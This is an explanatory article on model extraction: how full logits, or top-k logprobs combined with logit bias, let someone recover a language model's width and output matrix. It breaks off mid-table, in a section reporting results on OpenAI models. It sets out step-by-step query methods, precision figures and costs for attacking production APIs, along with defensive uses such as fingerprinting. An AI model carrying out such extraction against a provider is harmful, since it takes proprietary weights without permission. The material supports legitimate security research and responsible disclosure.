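# Recovering a language model's parameters from its logits and activations

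## What does a model API expose, and what counts as recovering parameters?

A language model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model predicts the next piece of a text. Most companies with leading models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send in a text and get an answer back. Parameter recovery means working out the weights from what the API returns.

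Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues made model stealing through prediction APIs a research subject in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Their simplest target was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of n input features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The services they attacked returned that probability to many digits. Inverting the conversion turns each answer into a linear equation in n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, they extracted exact equivalents of models they had trained there themselves, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. When a service returned only the predicted category, their attacks still closely approximated the model but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

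Copying a model can save money, because training is expensive and a customer with a copy can stop paying for queries. Tramèr and colleagues listed two further motives: inferring private training data from the model, and evading it where it serves as a spam or fraud filter. Developers of large language models have cited both competition and safety for withholding basic facts such as model size. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the width of several commercial models, and the whole last weight matrix of some, through the ordinary API.

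Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators who can inspect a model's internal values will find dangerous capabilities they would miss by only asking it questions. Charnock and colleagues also list reverse engineering among the risks of such access. How much access a provider can safely give outsiders therefore depends on how much of the model each kind of access reveals.

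### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and they turn a prompt into an answer in much the same way. Given the prompt "The last ferry leaves at", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token occupies one position. For each position, the model looks up the token's vector in a table with one entry per vocabulary token. This vector is the position's first hidden state. It contains d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

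The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, each with two parts. Attention lets each position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions, so the hidden state for "at" can pick up information about ferries and departures. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one weight matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each part adds its result to the hidden state, whose length stays d. Most of a large model's weights are in these layers.

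After the last layer comes a normalization step, which rescales the vector to a standard size. What comes out is the final hidden state, h. The output matrix W, which has one row for each vocabulary token and d columns, then turns h into logits, the raw scores of all the tokens that could come next. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. The softmax function makes the logits positive and scales them to sum to one:

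p = softmax(W h), where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and z = W h.

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. The model computes such a list at every position. To write text, the service draws a token from the list at the last position, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Many APIs report probabilities as logprobs, their natural logarithms. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so a logprob is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google model classifies a lukewarm restaurant review. "Neutral" gets a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 97.9, 0.8 and 0.4 percent. The first two logprobs differ by 4.8005, and so do their logits, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. A user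 who sees logprobs therefore knows the logits except for one constant per position.

The LLaMA models, whose weights Meta released, have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so their list of logits is about four to eight times as long as the vector h that produces it. In the largest of these models, W has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is roughly 0.4 percent of the model's 65 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens.

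The last step of a transformer resembles the logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues solved, in that the scores are linear in W. But their attacker chose the input to the linear step and so knew it exactly, whereas a language model's user chooses only the prompt. The earlier layers compute the vector h from that prompt, so the user knows neither factor in the product W h.

### Levels of access

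What a user can learn depends on which of these quantities the service returns, and on which of them the user can change. From least to most:

| Level | What the user sees or controls |
|---|---|
| Text only | Tokens drawn from softmax(W h) |
| Top-k logprobs | The k largest entries of log softmax(W h) |
| Logit bias | The user adds numbers b to chosen logits, and the service computes softmax(W h + b) |
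| Full logits | Every entry of W h |
| Reading activations | The final hidden state h, earlier hidden states, and other values computed inside the layers |
| Editing activations, gradients | The user overwrites an internal value and sees what changes, or receives gradients: the rates at which an output changes as each internal value changes |
| Weights | W and every other matrix in the model |

The order is rough. In particular, logit bias is a control rather than an output, and a service may offer it with or without logprobs.

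Most paying customers of the strongest models now get little besides text. In Anthropic's interface for programs written for OpenAI's API, the logprobs and logit bias settings have no effect, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. OpenAI still has both options. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, allows up to 20 logprobs per position and a bias between −100 and 100 on each chosen token, though support varies by model. OpenAI's top models don't support logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop logprobs from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and they can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can turn it off in three smaller or older models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

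Google seems to have moved the same way, though the evidence is thinner and comes from customers' reports. In July 2025 Dong announced logprobs for up to 20 alternatives per token, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs but the newer models did not, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Another user, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quoted an error message to the same effect for two preview models that had returned logprobs until that day.

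Full logits are even rarer, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can get its full logits but has no need to recover the parameters because they already have them.

Mostly, only the developer's own staff can access activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them query the model and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Their next category, grey-box access, includes logprobs, logits and some activations. White-box access also lets evaluators change internal states and obtain gradients. Developers can provide all of this through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers, and some researchers want this arrangement for outside study of closed models.

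Papers use the term "white-box" differently. Tramèr and colleagues used it for models that the user could download. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, an evaluator can have white-box access without ever holding a copy of the weights. Calling this access white-box leaves open whether the evaluator could reconstruct the weights.

### Three aims

People use "model extraction" just as loosely, for at least three different aims. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard way of sorting them.

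The easiest aim is a copy that scores as well as the original on a task, even if the two get different questions wrong. The copier sends the original many inputs, collects its answers, and trains a new model on the pairs. Much of the literature is about this kind of copying. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines model extraction as replicating the functionality of a target model.

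A harder aim is a model that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues call this functional equivalence, and they use fidelity for the weaker property of agreeing with the original on a chosen range of inputs. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates how fidelity differs from accuracy, the first aim, with a line that is supposed to separate crosses from dots but puts two of each on the wrong side. An accurate copy would correct all four errors, whereas a faithful copy would repeat them. Someone who wants to use the copy for free has reason to prefer the accurate one. The faithful copy is more useful for planning an attack on the original, because a weakness in it is likely to be a weakness in the original too.

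The third aim, parameter recovery, is to find the actual weights, to the extent that what the user can observe determines them. Unlike the other two aims, it can succeed in part. Someone who has recovered only W knows the exact values of a fraction of a percent of a large model's weights, but cannot generate text with them because the layers that compute h are missing. Training a good imitation gives a working model but does not reveal any of the original's weights.

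Distillation belongs with the first aim. Technically, it means training one model on the output probabilities of another, though people now also use the word for training on text that another model wrote. The new model may have a different width or number of layers, and nothing in the procedure brings its weights closer to those of the original. Even someone who knew the full training procedure would not recover the weights by repeating it. Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment in which they and their co-authors ran the original developer's training procedure twice and got different models, because of the random starting weights, the random order of the training data, and small irregularities in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. Training on a model's answers and solving for its weights are therefore separate techniques, and a defence against one may not work against the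 other.

### Why "up to symmetry"

No one can recover weights exactly from a model's outputs, however many queries they make, because different weights can produce identical outputs. A very small network is enough to show it. Let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, and let a network with two neurons compute

y = 3 · ReLU(2x) + 5 · ReLU(−x).

The first neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, and the second has −1 and 5. Swapping the neurons, along with their weights, changes the stored lists of weights, but the network adds the same two terms in the other order, so y is the same for every x. A change that alters the weights but nothing the user can observe is called a symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, and a user can't distinguish them by querying the outputs.

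Jagielski and colleagues give two more examples. The first halves a neuron's input weight and doubles its output weight, which turns 3 · ReLU(2x) into 6 · ReLU(x), the same function. The second adds a dead neuron, one that never contributes to the output. The rescaling relies on a property of ReLU, but the swap works for any function that a layer applies to all its neurons alike, so it also works in the MLPs of language models. They conclude that someone who sees only inputs and outputs can learn at most which family of indistinguishable networks the original belongs to. In practice this doesn't matter to a thief, because every network in the family behaves identically.

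Which changes count as symmetries depends on what the user can see. Suppose the service also returned the value of each neuron in the small network. At x = 1, the original values are 2 and 0. They become 0 and 2 after the swap, and 1 and 0 after the rescaling. The user could then detect either change with a single query, even though neither affects y.

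## How do full logits reveal a model's width and its output matrix?

Suppose an API returned the full logit vector z = W h for any prompt. Carlini and colleagues worked out their method on this easy case before rebuilding full logits from APIs that return only a few numbers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes a very similar method, developed independently at about the same time.

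A user who knows neither W nor h can still work out the model's width, because W is the same for every prompt and has far more rows than columns.

### Why the logits have only d dimensions

Let m be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so that W has m rows and d columns. Call the columns w₁ to w_d, each a list of m numbers, and call the entries of the hidden state h₁ to h_d. Multiplying out the product gives

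z = W h = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d.

The logits are always a weighted sum of the same d columns of the output matrix, and the prompt changes only the weights. The weighted sums of d fixed vectors form a subspace of dimension at most d, just as the weighted sums of two non-parallel arrows from the same point form a plane through that point. Each logit vector has m entries, but all the logit vectors the model can produce lie in this much smaller subspace.

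Suppose the user sends n prompts and makes the n logit vectors the columns of a matrix Z. The hidden states behind them, which the user never sees, form a matrix H with d rows and n columns, and Z = W H. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The columns of Z all lie in the same subspace of dimension at most d, where at most d vectors can be independent, so the rank of Z is at most d however many prompts the user sends.

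The rank of Z equals d if the columns of W are linearly independent and the prompts produce at least d linearly independent hidden states. The first condition means that W x is zero only when x is zero. A group of logit vectors then satisfies a linear relation exactly when the hidden states behind them satisfy the same relation, so Z has the same rank as H. As the user adds varied prompts, the rank climbs to d and stops there. Carlini and colleagues consider a failure of either condition very unlikely, because all the hidden states, or all the columns of W, would have to lie in a subspace of dimension less than d.

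Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (2, −1), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (2, 0, 1, 1), and (1, 1) gives (1, 3, 2, 1). A third hidden state, (2, 1), is the sum of the first two, so its logits, (3, 3, 3, 2), are the sum of the first two logit vectors. Someone who sees only the logits can check this addition and conclude that the three logit vectors have rank 2.

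They can also find equations that will hold for every later output. In all three vectors, the third logit is the average of the first two, and the fourth is half the first plus a sixth of the second. The first two logits therefore determine the other two, so the number of logits that can vary independently is two, the same as the model's width.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved the theorem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, before it was used to steal models, as a limit on how well a language model can predict. They argued that real language probably needs a matrix of log probabilities with a rank far above d, in which case no model with a single softmax can match it, however powerful the layers below. They removed the limit on the rank by averaging several softmax distributions, and their model beat earlier ones on standard tests of next-word prediction. Most language models still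 use a single softmax, so the limit applies to them.

### Finding the rank of inexact numbers

With exact numbers, the user could count independent columns. But production models may compute in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and rounding errors make a column that should be the sum of two others differ slightly from that sum. The column then counts as independent, so the rank keeps growing past d.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) measures how far the collected logit vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first is the direction in m-dimensional space along which the vectors extend the most, the second is the direction perpendicular to it along which they extend the most, and so on. Each direction has a singular value, the square root of the sum of the squared extents of all the vectors along it. If no vector extends along a direction, its singular value is zero, so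 the number of nonzero singular values is the rank. Rounding turns the zeros into small positive numbers.

In the example, the three logit vectors have singular values of 6.92, 2.02 and 0. If the service returned 2.001 instead of 2 for the very last logit, the third singular value would become about 0.0005 and the rank would, strictly speaking, be 3.

Carlini and colleagues therefore divide each singular value by the next one and look for the largest ratio. Here the ratios are 3.4 and about 3,800, so the width is 2. A fixed cutoff would also work, but only if the user knew the size of the rounding errors in advance. Looking for the largest difference would wrongly give a width of 1, because 6.92 and 2.02 are further apart than 2.02 and 0.0005. Real output matrices are lopsided in the same way. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that the output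 matrix of Meta's LLaMA 2 13B has one very large singular value, whose direction largely reflects how common each token is, followed by a long tail that falls off only at the very end.

Carlini and colleagues illustrated the method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were substantial, which showed only that the width was at least as large as the number of prompts. Prompts beyond 2,048 added no more substantial values. Finlayson and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, using single-token prompts and collecting about 1,000 more outputs than each model's width. In each case, the singular values dropped exactly at the model's width.

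To find the width alone, the user almost always needs only the logits of somewhat more than d tokens, not all m. Any set of tokens that stays the same for each prompt will work, because deleting rows from Z preserves the relations between its columns. In the example, the third vector is still the sum of the other two if the user looks only at tokens 1, 2 and 4.

The sharp drop in singular values comes from the shape of W and appears in logits taken one token position at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for similar structure over longer stretches of text. They built matrices of logits, with a row for each opening of a text and columns for possible continuations, and found that low-rank matrices approximate them well. This low-rank structure emerges only during training and does not follow from the shape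 of W. The singular values decline gradually, following a power law, so there is no sudden drop that would reveal the width.

### Logprobs work too, after centring

An API that returns a value for every token is more likely to return logprobs than logits. A prompt's logprobs differ from its logits by a constant, and that constant varies from prompt to prompt, so the addition in the example doesn't work for logprobs. In the table below, the first two logprob vectors add up to (−3.12, −3.12, −3.12, −4.12), which is not the third vector.

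| Hidden state | Logits | Logprobs | Either one, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (−0.63, −2.63, −1.63, −1.63) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3, 2, 1) | (−2.49, −0.49, −1.49, −2.49) | (−0.75, 1.25, 0.25, −0.75) |
| (2, 1) | (3, 3, 3, 2) | (−1.21, −1.21, −1.21, −2.21) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75) |

Centring a vector, which means subtracting its average from every entry, restores the relation. Since log pᵢ = zᵢ − c, the average logprob is the average logit minus c. Subtracting this average from each logprob cancels c and leaves the logit minus the average logit, so centred logprobs equal centred logits. In the last column of the table, the first two rows therefore add up to the third again.

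Centring does not raise the rank. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, note that centring is linear, so one can apply it to W instead of to the outputs. The centred logits equal C W h, where C is the matrix that subtracts averages, and C W still has only d columns. Without centring, a user will usually overcount by one, as in the example, where the three vectors of raw logprobs are independent. The error can't be larger, because adding a constant to each prompt's outputs changes the rank by at most 1, as Yang and colleagues proved.

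A user working from logprobs can't recover the average row of W, because C W is W with that row subtracted from every row. Adding the same row to every row of W shifts all the logits for a given prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. This is one more symmetry of the model for someone who sees only probabilities.

### From the width to the output matrix

The SVD that reveals the width also produces a version of W. It splits Z into three factors, Z = U Σ Vᵀ. After the user discards everything beyond the first d singular values, the d columns of U are the directions, Σ is a d-by-d matrix with the singular values on its diagonal, and V records how much each prompt uses each direction. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so Vᵀ V is the identity matrix. Since Z also equals W H, multiplying both expressions by V on the right gives

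W (H V) = U Σ.

The user can compute the right-hand side from the logits alone. On the left, H V is some d-by-d matrix, which Carlini and colleagues call G, so the user has found W·G.

The small example shows this without an SVD. The first two logit vectors, (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 2, 1), form the columns of a matrix with rows (2, 1), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 1). This matrix equals W·G, where the columns of G are the two hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1). Any d linearly independent logit vectors from a real model would work the same way, though an SVD of a larger collection is numerically more accurate.

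Collecting more logits can't remove G, because for any invertible G, the matrix W·G combined with the hidden state G⁻¹h gives the same logits as W combined with h. This alone doesn't prove that W can't be recovered exactly, since the layers below might be unable to produce G⁻¹h. Carlini and colleagues therefore proved that for every common transformer design, there is another model with a different W and identical outputs, so W can't be recovered exactly. The normalization step before W limits which matrices G can be, but always leaves more than one possibility.

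W·G preserves every linear relation among the tokens' rows. In the example, the third row is the average of the first two in both W and W·G. Token 3 can therefore never score higher than both token 1 and token 2, so it can never be the model's single most likely token. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a user could search for such tokens in a closed model from W·G, whereas earlier methods seemed to need W itself.

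W·G does not preserve the lengths of W's rows or the angles between them. The first two rows of W have a dot product of −3, which would suggest that the model treats these tokens as opposites in some respect, but in W·G their dot product is +3. The user also can't read any individual weight of W from W·G.

The user can recover hidden states with the same ambiguity. Given a logit vector z, the user can solve (W·G) x = z to get x = G⁻¹h, which contains all the information in the final hidden state h, but in unknown coordinates. This is enough for some purposes. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used such vectors to recover prompts hidden from the user. They took the logprobs of about d tokens, subtracted the logprob of one reference token to cancel the constant, and fed the results to a second model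 trained to guess the prompt. With a single token position, this worked about as well as an older method that used the logprobs of the entire vocabulary, as expected if d numbers hold the same information. The shorter vectors also made it practical to use many positions at once, which let them recover 60 percent of programming prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method.

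### Tests on open models

Checking the method requires models whose weights are public, so Carlini and colleagues ran it on two sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. To measure the error in W, they found the d-by-d matrix that brings the recovered matrix as close as possible to the true one, then took the root mean square of the remaining differences between entries.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
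|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

For comparison, a randomly initialized matrix differs from the true weights by about 2 × 10⁻², roughly 30 to 700 times the errors in the table. The alignment step uses the true W, which an outsider wouldn't have, so the test shows that the method finds W·G, not that an outsider could find W. The alignment step couldn't create a close match by itself, because for LLaMA 7B it adjusts only about 17 million numbers to fit 131 million.

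The width is also a clue to a model's total size. Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 7B have the same width and nearly the same number of parameters, because developers tend to keep width and depth in proportion. But a mixture-of-experts model can have far more parameters than its width suggests, because each layer has many alternative MLPs, of which it uses only a few for each token.

GPT-2 Small is the one clear miss, 11 short of the true width. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues collected the model's final hidden states for 10,000 prompts and computed their singular values directly. At the model's default precision, the hidden states varied in only 757 directions. In 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. The hidden states vary so little in those directions that rounding errors hide them at the default precision, so the method's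 estimate of 757 was correct for that precision.

The width estimate can also be too high if a faulty script corrupts the collected outputs. Finlayson and colleagues note that such corruption can only add dimensions.

A direction that barely affects the logits may still matter to the layers before the output matrix. Cancedda studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA 2's output matrix. In the 13B model, an early layer writes a large vector into these directions at the first token position, and attention heads in later layers put their excess attention on that position. The last few layers erase the vector before it reaches the output, so it would not be detectable from the logits alone.

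In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) discarded much more information than rounding does. They kept only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, replaced each token's logit with its place in the ranking, centred the vectors and ran the same SVD. On a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the singular values still dropped sharply after the 512th, which is the model's width, and the first 512 directions approximately matched the subspace of the true W. Their proof that this works assumes that the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is only roughly true, and that all tokens' logits vary by about the same amount, which held well for most tokens. The match improved as they added rankings but remained much coarser than the match from logits.

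### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

The same outputs also reveal which of two common normalization steps, RMSNorm or LayerNorm, the model applies just before W. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, without changing its direction. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's d entries, so that they sum to zero, and then rescales the vector. Vectors whose entries sum to zero span only d − 1 dimensions, so one might expect a LayerNorm model to look one dimension narrower than it is.

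LayerNorm's outputs usually span all d dimensions, even though they lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional set. This is because LayerNorm normally ends by adding a learned bias, the same vector every time, which shifts the set away from the origin. Similarly, a tabletop is flat, but arrows drawn from a point on the floor to places on the tabletop span three dimensions, while arrows from one place on the tabletop to another span only two.

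To detect LayerNorm, Carlini and colleagues subtract the logits for one prompt from the logits for all the others, which cancels the bias, and compute the singular values again. The model uses LayerNorm if the width appears to fall by one, and RMSNorm if it stays the same.

In 32-bit arithmetic this worked every time. At lower precision it worked only after subtracting the average of all the outputs instead of a single output, and it helped to compute that average in low precision before switching to 64 bits for the SVD. With these adjustments, the drop appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. It also appeared in logprobs from ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models.

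All the open RMSNorm models they knew of lacked bias terms, so the test might have been detecting biases instead. They therefore tried it on Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that has both RMSNorm and biases, and found no drop.

### The image as an identifier

Carlini and colleagues treated the recovered subspace mainly as a security problem. In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues define the model's image as the set of all outputs that W can produce, and propose that customers use it to check what a provider is serving.

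A user can test whether an output came from a given model with a standard least-squares fit, without knowing the prompt that produced it. The user finds the weighted sum of d known outputs from the model that comes closest to the new one. If the distance is zero, apart from rounding, the output lies in the model's image. In the four-token example, the logits (1, 3, 2, 2) fail the test because the first two entries require the fourth to be 1. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with an output from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, saved at training step 120,000. The output lay in the image of that version and no other, including the versions saved just before and after. Two different d-dimensional subspaces of a much larger space overlap very little, so an output from one model almost never lies in the image of another by accident.

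A customer who checks the image regularly could also tell what kind of change a provider has made. If neither the logits nor the image has changed, the model is the same. If the logits have changed but the image has not, W is unchanged, and the provider has probably altered a hidden system prompt or retrained only some of the other layers. If the image has changed, that suggests the provider has retrained the whole model.

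Finlayson and colleagues suggest that one could recognize LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix, because the old and new versions of W would differ only by a low-rank matrix. They left finding an efficient way to do this to future work.

Such tests can be too sensitive. In their 2026 paper, Finlayson and colleagues sampled 100 complete token rankings from the 70-million-parameter model, then trained it for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated W could not produce any of the 100 rankings. A company that secretly resells an open model against its licence could therefore escape detection with a little fine-tuning. A mismatch doesn't show that two models are unrelated, although a match is strong evidence that two services run the same W.

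A match between outputs and a model's image proves little if someone had a motive to fake it, because anyone who can collect d independent outputs from the model can compute its image and then make up logprobs that lie in it. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) did this with several open models, adjusting each model's outputs to fit the images of the others.

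## How was this done to production models that return only a few numbers?

The method for finding the width and the output matrix needs thousands of complete logit vectors, and commercial APIs returned none. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for at most the five most likely tokens at each generated position. It also had a logit bias option, which developers use to ban words or steer the output, that let a user add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. each found that combining these two options reveals every logit, up to an additive constant for each prompt. The singular value decomposition then works as before.

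### Comparing each token with a reference

Adding a large positive bias to any token moves it into the top five, so the service returns its logprob. If the service returned logits, the user could subtract the bias and move on to the next five tokens. Logprobs are harder to use because the bias also changes the constant subtracted from the logits to produce them.

The solution is to compare two tokens in the same answer. Suppose the user adds B to the logit of token i and nothing to the logit of token R. Let c be the new constant, which the user doesn't know. The two logprobs in the answer are

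yᵢ = zᵢ + B − c and y_R = z_R − c.

Subtracting one from the other removes c, which leaves

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

If the service reports only the top two logprobs for the four-token model from the previous section, with logits (2, 0, 1, 1), token 2 never appears because its logit is the lowest. The user adds a bias of 5 to that logit. The model then computes its probabilities from (2, 5, 1, 1), and the service reports −0.083 for token 2 and −3.083 for token 1. Subtracting token 1's logprob from token 2's gives 3, and subtracting the bias of 5 gives −2, which matches the difference between their original logits.

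The reference R is normally the prompt's most likely token, which stays in the top five as long as the user raises the logits of no more than four others. Each query therefore gives four new logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. The user recovers each logit only relative to z_R, and can set z_R to zero. Doing so shifts all the logits for that prompt by the same amount, and centring them removes the shift.

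Both teams also tried to get five logits per query by dropping the reference token and using the fact that the original probabilities sum to one as the missing equation. This worked worse in practice because a large bias gives the five lifted tokens almost all of the probability, and the calculation depends on the remainder, which is so small that rounding errors distort it. Carlini and colleagues had to repeat queries with adjusted biases, so the method used more queries than the simpler one. It also recovered the logits with half as many correct bits. Two other groups published similar procedures before Carlini and colleagues released theirs. One avoided the rounding problem by starting with a small bias and raising it until every token had appeared.

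OpenAI charged by the token, and each query to GPT-3.5 Turbo carried seven tokens of overhead. To spread this cost, Carlini and colleagues made the model repeat one token many times. They gave that token a large bias and four others a smaller one, enough to put them in the top five but below the repeated token. Each repetition lengthens the text by one token, so each position in the answer shows those four tokens' logits for a new prompt.

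### Working from one logprob, or from none

Carlini and colleagues then considered much more restrictive interfaces. In one, the service reports only the top token's logprob, and the user can either leave a token's logit alone or lower it by 1. The user can't raise a hidden token's logit to make it the top token, but lowering it makes every other token slightly more likely, so the reported logprob rises.

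Let p be the probability of the hidden token. Lowering its logit by 1 divides its term in the softmax sum by e, so the sum shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − 1/e)p. The top token's logprob rises from y to y′, and solving for p gives

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e).

In the four-token example, lowering token 2 raises token 1's logprob from −0.6265 to −0.5797. The formula gives p = 0.072, which is correct.

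This takes one query per logit, plus one without any bias, but it is imprecise for unlikely tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary. Lowering the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top logprob by about 0.0000006, which is only about five times the smallest step between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

A user can work out the gaps between logits even without logprobs. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, needed the probability of every possible next token to reconstruct prompts that a service hides from its users. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the service picks tokens, to zero, so it always returned the most likely token. They then searched for the smallest bias that made a given token the output. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the top token's.

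Morris and colleagues found the gap by binary search. Suppose the user in the four-token example knows that the gap for token 2 is between 0 and 10. The service returns token 2 with a bias of 5 and again with 2.5, token 1 with 1.25 and 1.875, and token 2 with 2.1875. After these five queries, the gap must lie between 1.875 and 2.1875. Each further query halves the interval, so each extra bit of precision takes one more query for every token in the vocabulary.

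Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed by biasing up to 300 tokens at once. If the service returns token k, then k's biased logit is at least as high as every other token's, so a single answer gives hundreds of inequalities. A program combines the inequalities from all the answers so far and keeps an interval of possible values for each logit.

Setting each token's bias according to the midpoint of its interval works, but the service then keeps returning the tokens with the widest intervals, and the user learns little about the others. A better rule is to bias each token so that it overtakes the reference token only if its logit lies in the top 2 percent of its interval. If all values in the intervals are equally likely, the service then returns the reference token with a probability of 1 in 301. This rule spreads the answers more evenly over the tokens, so the user learns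 more from each answer.

Carlini and colleagues measured the average number of bits in each recovered logit that agreed with the true one. A 32-bit floating-point number stores 23 bits after its leading digit, so a score of 23 is close to perfect.

| Method | What the service returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| All five places, no reference | Top five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
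| Lowering one token by 1 | Top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | Text only | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens at once, midpoints | Text only | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens at once, balanced answers | Text only | 18.0 | 3.7 |

All six methods need some form of logit bias. The best method that works without logprobs uses about 15 times as many queries as the reference-token method and is less precise.

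A counting argument limits how much anyone could improve on this. Suppose each logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length B, independently of the others, and the user wants to know it to within ε. Picking out one of B/ε possible values takes log₂(B/ε) bits of information. An answer is a single token, so if the user biases N tokens at a time, it carries about log₂ N bits. The number of queries per logit is therefore at least

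log₂(B/ε) / log₂ N.

With B = 100 and N = 300, the bound is 1.53 queries for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. For 18 bits it is about 3.0, so the best text-only method, at 3.7, has little room for improvement under these assumptions. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic. Most real logits bunch together instead of spreading evenly over the range, so a method that used this might need fewer queries. The bound also doesn't apply to services that return logprobs, because an answer with five precise numbers carries far more information than the name of one token.

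### Results on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues found the basic method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on the APIs of models like ChatGPT. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable and several others that variants of the attack might affect. They published after the customary 90 days, once Google and OpenAI had both restricted using logprobs and logit bias together.

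The researchers tested only models for which they had permission in advance. OpenAI gave permission for five, and no other provider's production models were available on those terms. The method also applied to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, whose APIs had the necessary options, but the paper gives no results for either. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias.

For all five models, they used the reference-token method, which was both the cheapest and the most precise.

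| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix | Error in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
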